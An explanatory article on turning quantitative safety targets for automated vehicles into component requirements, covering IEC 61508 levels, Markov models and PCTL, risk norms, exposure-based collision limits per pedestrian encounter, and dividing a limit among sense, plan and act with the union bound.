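# Quantitative Safety Targets for Components and Probabilistic Requirements in PCTL

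## Safety targets, formal models and failure probabilities

A quantitative safety target is an upper limit on the probability or rate of a stated kind of harm or failure, for instance at most one serious collision per million hours of driving. Engineers set such targets for aircraft, railway signals, industrial machinery and, more recently, self-driving vehicles. The target applies to the whole system operating in its environment. But one company may build the sensors, another the brakes and a third the software that decides when to brake, and each tests its own part long before a finished vehicle exists. Someone therefore has to translate the target into requirements that each company can meet, and show that the whole system will meet the target if every part meets its requirements.

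Testing only the finished vehicle would avoid the problem but require hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Krook (2022), in *Formal Methods and Safety for Automated Vehicles*, cites a figure of 255 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 percent confidence, that an automated vehicle matches the safety record of American drivers. One fatality raises the distance to 402 million miles, and a change to the design means testing again. Testing components separately takes much less effort, but the results may not establish that the vehicle is safe. System requirements concern what the vehicle does on the road, while component requirements concern the signals that pass between a component and its neighbours. If the component requirements permit behaviour that the system requirement forbids, every part can pass its tests and the vehicle can still be unsafe. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues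 (2022) aim to close this gap in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*.

Developers use a safety case to show that no such gap remains. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it consists of requirements, evidence, and the arguments that connect the two. Safety cases have long been used in other industries and are now central to the law on automated driving. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems and built them around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's guide to one of the drafts, adds that manufacturers must monitor their vehicles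 in service and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities.

### The forms a target takes

Some safety functions sit idle until something goes wrong. For an emergency shutdown system the natural measure is the probability that it fails when called on, the probability of failure per demand. Other functions work all the time, and for those engineers use a rate, the number of dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems, has a scale for each, divided into four safety integrity levels. The book chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces both scales:

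| Safety integrity level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

According to the chapter, the lower ends of the ranges in the top row mean that nobody may claim under the standard to do better than one failure in 100,000 demands or in a billion hours. Read literally, they would require a level 4 function to fail occasionally.

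A target can also be a mean time between accidents. In automated driving, a risk norm is usually the shortest acceptable mean time between accidents of a given severity. If the accident rate is constant, the mean time is one divided by the rate (The 61508 Association, *Reliability and Availability*, 2024). A mean time of 1,000,000 hours between serious collisions is therefore a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about 0.009 collisions per year (8,760 hours) of non-stop driving.

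Converting an hourly target into a probability per demand requires the exposure, which is how often the vehicle meets the situation in which harm can occur. For urban roads at 70 km/h, Krook and colleagues assume one encounter with a pedestrian every 10,000 hours. A million hours then contain 100 encounters, and at most one of them may end in a collision. The limit is therefore 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01 per encounter. If encounters are ten times as frequent, the limit drops to 0.001 for the same target.

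A failure rate is not a probability, though the two are easily confused. The 61508 Association gives the example of a population in which about 2 percent of people die each year. Multiplying 0.02 by seventy years gives 1.4, which cannot be a probability. With a constant rate λ, the probability of at least one event in a time t is 1 − e^(−λt). At a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, this probability is almost exactly 10⁻⁶ for one hour and about 63 percent for a million hours, although multiplying the rate by the time would give 100 percent. Presumably for this reason, IEC 61508 no longer uses the phrase "probability of dangerous failure per hour", but it keeps the abbreviation PFH, as Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Calculation of PFH*. Aviation still uses similar wording, such as "average probability per flight hour" in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator,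 the FAA.

The constant rate is also an approximation. The 61508 Association accepts it for a component's useful life but warns that the actual rate for similar components can differ by a factor of three in either direction. For some equipment, no figure is available. The FAA considers the probabilities impossible to determine for aircraft evacuation equipment because so many different events can lead to an evacuation, so it asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

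### Sense, plan and act

Krook and colleagues divide an automated driving system into three components. *Sense* perceives the surroundings, *plan* decides when and how to act, and *act* carries out the decision through the brakes, engine and steering. Other road users react to what the vehicle does, and *sense* picks up their reactions, which completes a feedback loop.

The loop makes some components much harder to test alone than others. An engineer can play recorded sensor data into *sense* and compare its output with what was really on the road. Krook explains that this doesn't work for *plan*, because a recording is valid only as long as the planner makes the same decisions as the vehicle that recorded it. If the planner brakes where that vehicle drove on, the rest of the recording shows traffic that would never have occurred. Planning errors can also take a long time to surface. For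 example, a planner that decides to drive past a pedestrian standing too close to the road can no longer stop in time if the pedestrian steps out. On most days the pedestrian stays off the road, so the error goes unnoticed.

An operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds and conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive itself. The conditions can include lighting, rain and traffic density. In the example from Krook and colleagues, the domain consists of urban roads up to 70 km/h and highways up to 100 km/h. The exposure figure and any limit per encounter that engineers derive from it apply only within this domain, and the safety argument does not cover driving outside it.

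### Random failures and design faults

Component failures can be random or systematic. A random hardware failure, such as a corroded brake line or a burnt-out circuit, occurs at an unpredictable time, and IEC 61508 attributes it to degradation of the hardware. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design error, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures will remove it. The International Labour Organization's ILO Encyclopaedia lists a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition and incorrect sensor data as typical triggers. The boundary between the two types is not perfectly sharp. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Morgan (2018) found the definition of random hardware failure incomplete and raised the case of stray photons that upset a bit in memory,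 where nothing has worn out.

The car industry has separate standards for two problems that cut across this division. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers performance deficiencies, where every part works as built but the result is still not good enough, for example because a sensor's range is too short.

IEC 61508 classes every software failure as systematic, so some engineers conclude that software failures don't belong in probability calculations. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, from the safety consultancy exida, reports that the standards committees decided to include only random failures in these calculations. For an automated vehicle, that would leave out most of what can go wrong in *sense* and *plan*. The chapter on IEC 61508 modes rejects the engineers' conclusion, and its argument seems right. A program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time, but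 that input arrives at random, so the failures do too. The same reasoning applies to a neural network that detects pedestrians and always misses the same few images. The failure probability therefore depends on both the software and its surroundings, which hardware engineers are less used to. It can change when the vehicle moves to another city, even if the code stays the same.

### Formal models and proofs

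A formal model is a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings that engineers can use to prove or compute properties. A transition system is a common kind of formal model. It consists of states and the possible steps between them, with labels such as "collision" on the relevant states. The requirement must also be precise, for example "no reachable state carries the label collision".

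The model includes assumptions about a component or the surroundings. For the pedestrian case, Krook and colleagues assume, among other things, that pedestrians move no faster than a fixed limit, that the estimate of a pedestrian's position is accurate to within a given tolerance, and that the vehicle's actual acceleration exceeds the requested one by no more than another tolerance. The guarantee is the property proved to hold whenever all the assumptions hold, in this case that there are no impacts with pedestrians.

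A model checker is a program that can search for a sequence of steps that breaks the requirement. Engineers can study any such counterexample it finds. If it establishes that none exists, that result is a proof that the model meets the requirement. Each test covers one pedestrian who sets off at one moment and at one speed. Because moments and speeds vary continuously, no finite number of tests can cover every combination. The proof covers every combination the model allows, however unlikely, and holds for any distribution of sensor errors, provided the errors stay within the tolerance.

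The proof covers only the model. Krook notes that any modelling error invalidates it, and if a real pedestrian runs faster than the assumed limit, the guarantee no longer applies to that encounter. A collision may not follow, but the proof does not rule one out. Testing is therefore still needed to check whether real components and roads behave as assumed.

### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

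A transition system specifies which steps between states are possible, and a Markov chain also gives the probability of each step. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) defines a Markov chain as a finite set of labelled states, one of which is the initial state, with a probability for each step from one state to another. The probabilities of the steps out of any state sum to 1. The next step depends only on the present state.

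A simple model can be drawn as three circles marked *clear road*, *pedestrian ahead* and *collision*, with each step representing one hour. One arrow from *clear road* loops back to it with probability 0.9999, and the other leads to *pedestrian ahead* with probability 0.0001, which is one encounter per 10,000 hours. One arrow from *pedestrian ahead* returns to *clear road* with probability 0.99, and the other leads to *collision* with probability 0.01. The only arrow from *collision* loops back to it with probability 1.

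This chain reproduces the earlier conversion. On average, it takes 10,000 steps to reach an encounter and one more to get through it, and a collision occurs after 100 encounters. The mean time to a collision is therefore 1,000,100 hours, which exceeds the million-hour target by 100 hours because the chain lets each encounter last a full hour. The chain also shows why a requirement has to specify a period or an encounter. However good its brakes are, a vehicle that drives forever will eventually reach *collision* with probability 1.

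The chain's next step depends only on its present state, so the chain has no record of how fast the vehicle was approaching. If speed matters, *pedestrian ahead* has to be split into several states, one for each range of speeds, and such splitting makes models grow quickly. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for one of the main software tools, includes a children's board game about picking fruit whose full model has around 22,500 states.

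Often a transition has no sensible probability because it depends on somebody's decision. A Markov decision process adds such choices to a Markov chain. Each state has one or more available actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) gives the example of a robot on a grid. In one square, the robot can try to move east or southeast. If it tries east, it gets there with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4, but the model gives no probability for the choice of east. A Markov chain is the special case in which every state has a single action.

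In the pedestrian model, *pedestrian ahead* might offer two actions, *brake* and *drive past*. Suppose braking leads to a collision with probability 0.01, as before, and driving past with probability 0.1 (an invented figure). The model now has a collision probability for each strategy, meaning each rule for choosing actions. Fixing the strategy makes the model purely probabilistic again. Which figure to use depends on who chooses the action. If the vehicle's own controller chooses, the designers can make it brake every time and rely on 0.01. If the choice belongs to an adversary, or to another road user whose habits nobody knows, a safety argument has to use the worst case, 0.1, which is ten times the vehicle's limit.

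Two methods connect models like these with a quantitative target. Krook and colleagues keep probabilities out of the model. They remove the number from the requirement, prove that no collision occurs as long as every assumption holds, and then limit how often each component may violate its assumption, so that the limits together stay within the permitted 0.01. The second method, probabilistic model checking, uses a model with probabilities on its transitions, such as a Markov chain or Markov decision process. Software then computes whether the model meets a requirement such as "an encounter ends in a collision with probability at most 0.01", written in a language like PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) trace this method to work on randomised algorithms in the 1980s and describe a later study in which researchers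 at the engineering company ABB evaluated the reliability of an industrial control system with more than 100 components. Krook and colleagues suggest that probabilistic model checking is worth investigating but do not pursue it. With either method, engineers need a separate source for how often the real components fail.

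## From an acceptable accident rate to a limit for one encounter

The limit of 0.01 per encounter follows from a target of one serious collision per million hours. To set such a target, regulators usually start from the accidents that human drivers already cause, and so far they have left most of the calculations to manufacturers.

### What regulators accept

European Union law contains a number, but only in a footnote. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs and in car parks. It defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall level is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful and competent drivers, and the state of the technology.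 The footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added requirements for automated parking but did not change the footnote.

Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) call the figure only an example in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving*, the guidance from the Commission's research centre. They suggest that manufacturers derive a threshold from the service that the vehicle resembles: taxis for a robotaxi, buses for a shuttle, trucks for driving between hubs. They also warn that accident databases use different definitions and miss different shares of accidents, and that sufficiently detailed data may not exist. The totals also don't separate careful, competent drivers from everyone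 else, and people involved in fatal accidents are especially unrepresentative. One remedy they propose is a stricter threshold than the data suggest.

A vehicle can therefore match the average and still drive worse than a careful person, because the average includes drunk and speeding drivers. The United Nations rules of June 2026 set a higher standard, requiring automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). The January draft specified a driver who is "competent and careful" (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026)). Sidley notes that the draft prescribed no single performance metric.

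Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, as Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) report in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*. They also found that the German rules use both "as good as" and "better than" human drivers, and that some passages would rule out any risk if taken literally.

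These criteria leave an engineer with little to design to. A fatality rate doesn't limit broken legs, and "competent and careful" isn't a number.

### The quantitative risk norm

In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) propose sorting the possible consequences of traffic incidents into classes by severity and giving each class a maximum frequency, which is lower for more severe consequences. Some classes can cover incidents in which nobody is hurt, such as a scraped bumper or a near miss that forces a cyclist to swerve.

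The norm would replace the hazard analysis in ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for malfunctions. In that analysis, engineers list possible malfunctions and the situations in which each could cause harm. They rate every combination by how severe the injuries could be, how likely the situation is, and how likely the people involved are to still avoid an accident. They use the ratings to set safety goals, each with an integrity level.

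Warg and colleagues see four problems with doing this for an automated vehicle. One is that the list of situations would be practically endless, so nobody could show that it was complete. Another is that exposure is no longer a fixed input. Engineers can take a human driver's exposure from statistics on how people use their cars, but the situations an automated vehicle gets into depend on its own earlier decisions.

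The third problem is that engineers can't always tell whether a malfunction is dangerous before they know how the vehicle will drive. Suppose a fault limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. This is a hazard for a human driver, who expects full braking to be stronger. An automated vehicle that knows about the fault can slow down and leave more room. If its designers also treat braking harder than 3 m/s² as uncomfortable, it should very rarely need to brake much harder than 4 m/s². Finally, the analysis uses the same frequency for all times and places, although snow depends on the season and the number of pedestrians depends on the time and place. That can make the design more cautious than necessary.

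With a risk norm, engineers classify incidents instead of situations. A type of incident might be a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h, and another a collision at 10 to 70 km/h. The types must not overlap, and every conceivable incident has to belong to one of them, so the list is complete by definition. Each type becomes a safety goal with its own maximum frequency. The engineers then estimate how often each type leads to each class of consequence. If f(j,k) is the frequency with which incidents of type k cause consequences of class j, and F(j) is the limit for that class, the norm requires

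f(j,1) + f(j,2) + … + f(j,n) < F(j) for every class j.

In the paper's example, 70 percent of the low-speed collisions cause light injuries and 30 percent cause moderate ones. Suppose the designers allow ten such collisions per million hours (an invented figure). Seven then count toward the limit for light injuries and three toward the limit for moderate injuries. If the limit for moderate injuries is four per million hours, all other types of incident together must cause fewer than one. If the designers can't achieve that, they have to allow fewer low-speed collisions.

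The budget covers every cause, so a worn-out part, a programming error and a sensor with too short a range all count against it. Analysing situations is still necessary for designing the vehicle, but it no longer determines what counts as safe. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) has since included this idea among its example solutions, as a quantitative acceptance criterion combined with a classification of incidents.

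### Norms, exposure and the limit for pedestrians

Warg and colleagues made up their numbers for illustration. Krook and colleagues draw on Swedish accident data and an estimate of total hours driven to set norms for collisions with pedestrians. They use impact speed as a stand-in for severity, since the two are highly correlated. The shortest acceptable mean time between accidents is 100,000 hours for impacts below 10 km/h. It rises tenfold with each higher speed class and reaches 1,000,000,000 hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop driving, for impacts above 40 km/h.

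Their exposure figures are assumptions, as the round numbers suggest:

| Speed on the road | Hours between encounters, urban roads | Hours between encounters, highways |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 100 | 100,000 |
| 50 km/h | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 70 km/h | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 100 km/h | – | 10,000,000 |

The earlier conversion to a limit per encounter works for any road and any severity. Let E be the exposure in hours, N the norm in hours and p the probability that an encounter ends in an accident of the given class. The accident rate p/E may not exceed 1/N, which gives

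p ≤ E/N.

On an urban road at 50 km/h, the limit for the mildest class is 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.01. For the gravest it is 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.000001. Out of a million encounters, up to 10,000 may end in an impact below 10 km/h, but only one in an impact above 40 km/h. The same division gives the limits for the other urban roads:

| Impact speed | Norm (hours) | Limit at 30 km/h | Limit at 50 km/h | Limit at 70 km/h |
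|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10 to 20 km/h | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 20 to 30 km/h | 10,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 30 to 40 km/h | 100,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Above 40 km/h | 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |

Two of the limits are 0.01: the one for the mildest impacts at 50 km/h, and the one at 70 km/h for impacts of 10 to 20 km/h, where the norm is a million hours. The limits are strictest on the slowest roads because pedestrians are most common there.

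No further correction is needed for a vehicle that uses several kinds of road, provided that E counts only the hours spent on the kind of road in question. If the accident rate stays within the norm on each kind of road, the average over all of them does too.

All five limits in a column apply at once. In their worked example, Krook and colleagues divide the 0.01 for the mildest class among *sense*, *plan* and *act*. But a failure that leads to a gentle bump in one encounter may lead to an impact at 45 km/h in the next. If a safety argument limits only the probability of some impact, without establishing how fast the impacts will be, it has to meet the strictest limit in the column. At 50 km/h this is 0.000001, ten thousand times lower than 0.01.

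On the highway at 100 km/h, the vehicle meets a pedestrian once in 10,000,000 hours. Dividing the norm for the mildest class by this rate gives 100, and since a probability can't exceed 1, there is effectively no limit. The vehicle could hit every pedestrian it met on the highway at an impact speed just under 10 km/h and stay within the norm. For impacts above 40 km/h the limit is 0.01, which is ten thousand times looser than on an urban road at 50 km/h. The limits are this loose because the norm counts accidents per hour of driving, and the vehicle rarely meets pedestrians on the highway. This is a reasonable way to protect the public as a whole, but it gives little protection to an individual pedestrian there, such as someone standing beside a broken-down car.

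### Slowing down to meet the norm

The formula can also show how fast an existing vehicle may drive. Rodrigues de Campos, Kianfar and Brännström used it this way in 2021 and called the method precautionary safety. As Krook and colleagues describe it, the method starts by simulating the collision-avoidance system to find the probability that braking from a given speed still ends in an impact of each severity. Dividing the exposure on a given road by this probability gives the expected time between such impacts. If that time is shorter than the norm, the vehicle may not drive that fast on that road.

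In one example, the vehicle travels at 60 km/h on an urban road in the 70 km/h category, where it meets a pedestrian every 10,000 hours. Each encounter has a 5 percent probability of an impact at 10 to 20 km/h, so the expected time between such impacts is 10,000 ÷ 0.05 = 200,000 hours. The norm requires 1,000,000 hours, so the vehicle has to drive more slowly. It would then need less distance to stop, and the simulations should show fewer and gentler impacts. The designers would repeat the calculation at lower speeds until the result met the norm for every class.

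This works only once there is a collision-avoidance system to simulate. Developers who want the vehicle to drive at 70 km/h learn that the 5 percent has to come down to 1 percent, but not which component to improve. They can keep changing the design and simulating it again, but Krook and colleagues prefer to derive component requirements from the limit before anyone has built the components.

*A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) makes the method less dependent on a fixed table by building it into a safety argument for a vehicle that adapts as it drives. The vehicle keeps a running estimate of its surroundings and of what its sensors and brakes can currently do. It combines this estimate with statistics on things it can't yet see, such as how often an animal runs into the road, to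 work out which manoeuvres would keep it within the norm. In a simple version, the vehicle would reject any planned path that is too risky. A more ambitious version would include the limits in the calculation that chooses the path, which could bring the driving closer to the optimum but needs much more computation.

Gyllenhammar and colleagues list open problems that include reliably estimating what the sensors can do, especially where the sensors rely on machine learning, and extending the method to every kind of accident. They also don't know whether the method will scale to a complete vehicle.

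*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to more than one kind of accident. In its simulations, a pedestrian steps into the road in front of a vehicle that has another car behind it. Hard braking may save the pedestrian but cause a rear-end collision, so a limit on pedestrian accidents alone could encourage the wrong behaviour. The framework checks driving decisions against limits on accidents, injuries and deaths together, and using several levels of injury improved safety in the simulations.

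### Where the conversion is weak

The exposure figure is the least certain part of the calculation. An encounter every 10,000,000 hours is one in more than 1,100 years of non-stop driving, so a few test cars can't establish it. Developers can start collecting exposure data before they have built the vehicle, and Gyllenhammar and colleagues add that crash statistics make developers less likely to miss a rare event altogether. They also propose that developers keep collecting data from vehicles in service to confirm or reject the exposure models.

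Even with perfect data, somebody has to decide what counts as an encounter. Encounters with any pedestrian near the road are frequent and nearly all harmless, while encounters with pedestrians who step out in front of the vehicle are rare and much more dangerous. Either definition works, as long as the exposure and the collision probability use the same one. Combining the exposure for people who step out with the collision probability for everyone on the pavement would make the vehicle look far safer than it is.

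Averages are a more serious problem. Suppose a vehicle spends 1 percent of its time on 50 km/h roads outside schools and meets a pedestrian there every 20 hours (both figures invented), while the average over all 50 km/h roads is one encounter per 1,000 hours. With a collision probability of exactly 0.01, the vehicle satisfies the norm of 100,000 hours for the mildest class. But outside schools it has a collision every 20 ÷ 0.01 = 2,000 hours, fifty times as often as the norm allows. The collision probability is also an average and may be much higher at night or in rain.

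EU law partly closes this gap. The regulation requires manufacturers to show that the vehicle doesn't increase risk overall or in any safety-relevant scenario (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving*, an addendum to the earlier guidance). The scenario requirement helps only if the scenarios are narrow enough. "Pedestrian crossing the road" would still group the school with the empty suburb. Precautionary safety can go further, since designers can add a limit for particular situations to the one for the whole fleet.

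Data cannot determine what the norm should be. Warg and colleagues say that how safe is safe enough remains an open question, and they expect society and customers to set an upper limit on what they will accept. They acknowledge that specifying how many people a vehicle may kill or injure per hour may seem controversial, but point out that existing standards already do so implicitly. Dividing the budget also raises ethical questions. If children were harder to detect than adults, designers could meet a low limit on total deaths even if everyone killed were a child, which hardly anyone would accept.

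The available figures differ widely. The norms that Krook and colleagues use would permit about 1.1 pedestrian deaths per hundred million hours, even if every pedestrian hit at more than 30 km/h died. The EU footnote would permit ten deaths in the same number of hours, though that figure also covers vehicle occupants and other road users.

*What is an acceptable risk?* (2025), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, objects to rates of this kind altogether, because a rate that looks tiny for one vehicle can still mean accidents across a large fleet. If 100,000 vehicles each use a driving system for 1,000 hours, at a rate of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, there is a nearly 10 percent chance that the system kills someone. At the EU's rate of 10⁻⁷, ten deaths would be expected. The paper proposes making critical events so unlikely that none would be expected in the whole fleet over the product's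 lifetime. The limit for each vehicle would then get stricter as the fleet grew, so a pedestrian's protection would depend partly on how many cars the manufacturer expected to sell.

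## Dividing the limit among components while proving the rest without probabilities

On an urban road at 50 km/h, no more than one encounter in a hundred may end in an impact below 10 km/h. Krook and colleagues turn this limit into separate requirements for the components *sense*, *plan* and *act*. They first prove, without using the probability, that no impact happens while every assumption holds. They then use the probability to limit how often each component may break its assumption.

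*Formalism in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2010) had described the same approach for fault-tolerant systems. Engineers prove that the system works as long as its components fail only in the assumed ways, and they separately estimate the probability that those assumptions hold. According to Rushby, the proof helps in practice because it forces designers to write down exactly what they assume. Many fault-tolerant systems fail because a component fails in a way the designers hadn't assumed.

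### The guarantee and the assumptions

Without its probability, the goal becomes "there are no impacts with pedestrians". In linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time, this is □¬collision, where □ means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not". Engineers can also use differential dynamic logic, which handles continuous motion. There the guarantee is [M]¬collision, which means that after every possible run of the model M, there is no collision.

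M consists of four assumptions. In the table, x, v and a are the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, and a_req is the acceleration the planner requests. x_p is the pedestrian's true position, x̂_p is the vehicle's estimate of it, and v_p is the pedestrian's sideways speed. The arrow means "if … then", and ∧ means "and".

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| M1 (*plan*) | ¬safe → a_req = a_min | If the situation is not safe, the planner requests the hardest possible braking. |
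| M2 (surroundings) | v ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ v_p ≤ 10 | The vehicle doesn't reverse, and the pedestrian's speed stays between 0 and 10. |
| M3 (*sense*) | (x_p ≤ range → x̂_p − x_p ≤ ε) ∧ (x_p ≥ x → x̂_p ≥ x) | Within sensor range, the estimate puts the pedestrian at most ε too far away. If the pedestrian is ahead of the vehicle, so is the estimate. |
| M4 (*act*) | a_min ≤ a_req ≤ a_max → a ≤ a_req + δ | If the request is within the vehicle's limits, the actual acceleration exceeds it by at most δ. |

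The word *safe* in M1 stands for a test that the designers still have to define. It might check whether the vehicle could still stop short of the pedestrian after any acceleration the planner might request now. M1 restricts the planner only when this test fails, so a neural network could do the everyday driving without affecting the proof. The models in *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) likewise let the everyday planner choose any acceleration within its bounds, which makes the proof independent of how that planner works.

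M3 and M4 limit only errors in the dangerous direction. M3 allows an estimate that puts the pedestrian too close, which makes the vehicle brake early, as long as the pedestrian still appears in front. M4 allows braking that is harder than the planner requested, but not braking that is weaker by more than δ.

The proof can come from a tool that checks a finished design, or from a synthesis tool that builds a planner to fit the assumptions. Krook and colleagues assume that a proof exists for M1 to M4 and don't carry one out. For *plan*, they have in mind a safety controller like the one that Selvaraj and two co-authors verified with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. That proof shows that the vehicle never exceeds a given speed at or beyond a given position. Selvaraj acknowledges that he assumed, rather than proved, that this is enough to avoid a collision.

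### Adding up the broken assumptions

Once there is a proof, an encounter in which all four assumptions hold throughout can't end in an impact. Every encounter that does end in an impact must therefore contain at least one broken assumption. Suppose for now that pedestrians always behave as M2 assumes. The broken assumption then belongs to *sense*, *plan* or *act*, which gives

P(impact) ≤ P(M3, M1 or M4 broken) ≤ P(M3 broken) + P(M1 broken) + P(M4 broken).

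The last step uses the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the vehicle meets its limit if the three probabilities add up to no more than 0.01.

For example, *sense* could have a limit of 0.006, *plan* 0.001 and *act* 0.003. In 1,000 encounters, *sense* may then break its assumption 6 times on average, *plan* once and *act* 3 times. On average, at most ten encounters therefore contain a broken assumption, and fewer do if two assumptions are sometimes broken in the same encounter, as when a snowstorm causes both a position error and weak braking. Because the limit of ten holds either way, developers don't have to show that the components fail independently.

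Rushby regarded dependence between assumptions as the main difficulty in combining their probabilities. The union bound avoids this difficulty by giving only an upper limit, which here is 0.01. If the three components failed independently, the exact probability of at least one broken assumption would be 1 − 0.994 × 0.999 × 0.997, or about 0.00997, which is only slightly lower.

Any other split with the same total would be just as valid, and Krook and colleagues say they chose theirs arbitrarily. In practice, developers would presumably give the largest share to the component that is hardest to improve, which is why *sense* gets the most in this illustration.

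### Choosing the sensor tolerance

The limit of 0.006 means little until someone chooses ε. Suppose the error in the estimated position is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 m (an invented figure). Only overestimates of the distance count toward the limit. The error exceeds 2.51 standard deviations in that direction with probability 0.006, so for a single estimate ε has to be about 1.26 m.

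But the vehicle estimates the position many times during an encounter, and M3 has to hold every time. With 20 estimates, the union bound keeps the total probability of failure within 0.006 if M3 fails for each estimate with a probability of at most 0.006 ÷ 20 = 0.0003. That requires a tolerance of 3.43 standard deviations, or about 1.72 m, which is enough however the errors are related. If, say, a misaligned camera made the same error in all 20 estimates, 1.26 m would be enough, because the estimates would all be within the tolerance or all be outside it.

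With 200 estimates, the tolerance rises only to about 2.01 m, because large errors are so rare in a normal distribution. But a real detector, such as a neural network, may also miss a pedestrian altogether, which must count as a broken assumption too. If this happens in one encounter in 200, it uses up 0.005 of the 0.006. Spreading the remaining 0.001 over 20 estimates requires a tolerance of about 1.95 m. If the network misses the pedestrian in more than 6 encounters in 1,000, no tolerance is large enough to meet the limit.

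The planner pays for the tolerance, because it has to treat every pedestrian as ε closer than the estimate. Suppose the brakes reliably provide 7 m/s² even after subtracting δ, and ignore the delay before they take effect. When the estimated distance is 15 m, the vehicle can be sure of stopping in time only if its speed is at most

v = √(2 × 7 × (15 − ε)).

For a tolerance of 1.26 m this is 49.9 km/h, for 1.72 m it is 49.1 km/h, and for 5 m it would be 42.6 km/h. If the designers insist on 50 km/h in that situation, the proof fails at the wider tolerances, and they need better brakes, a better detector or a planner that slows down earlier. The makers of *sense* and *plan* therefore have to agree on the ε in their specifications before they can work independently.

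### Testing the parts separately

Krook and colleagues see the main benefit in testing. Recorded data are largely enough to check *sense*, provided that the pedestrians in the recordings behave as M2 assumes. Engineers can start collecting the data before the other components exist, and the data stay valid when the planner changes because M3 doesn't depend on what the planner does. Precautionary safety derives a safe speed from simulated impacts. It requires enough of them in each speed class, whereas M3 requires none, and a change to the vehicle's software can make the old results useless.

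Much of the testing of *plan* can now use recordings too. A recording normally becomes invalid as soon as the planner makes a different decision, but the proof already covers the consequences of the planner's decisions. The remaining task is to check that the real software requests full braking for every input that counts as unsafe, and this check doesn't depend on what happens next.

*Act* still needs tests in which the vehicle moves and reacts, because the vehicle's acceleration depends on the brakes, the tyres and the road. A test driver or a simple program can request the accelerations, so these tests don't need a working camera or planner.

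### Grave impacts

The guarantee rules out impacts at any speed, so the 0.01 limit applies to all impacts combined. It doesn't ensure that impacts above 40 km/h on the same road stay within their limit of 0.000001.

One remedy is to apply the strictest limit to everything. Dividing 0.000001 in the same proportions as before gives *sense* a limit of 0.0000006, or about one broken assumption in 1.7 million encounters. If position errors were normally distributed, a tolerance of about 2.7 m would achieve this for 20 estimates. But this calculation relies on the normal distribution at more than five standard deviations, where hardly anyone would trust it, and the limit also requires a detector that almost never misses a pedestrian.

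Another remedy is to prove a separate guarantee for each class of impact, under weaker assumptions. Krook and colleagues' safety argument allows for this because it has a separate branch for each class. They work out only the branch for the mildest class and say that the others have an analogous structure.

The braking example shows how much weaker the assumptions could be. A vehicle at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 13.8 m to stop, but only about 5 m to slow to 40 km/h. If it starts braking at an estimated distance of 15 m and keeps braking, the guarantee "no impacts above 40 km/h" holds as long as the estimate is at most 10 m too long, whereas "no impacts" allows an error of only 1.26 m. A detector that is merely inaccurate should easily meet the 10 m limit.

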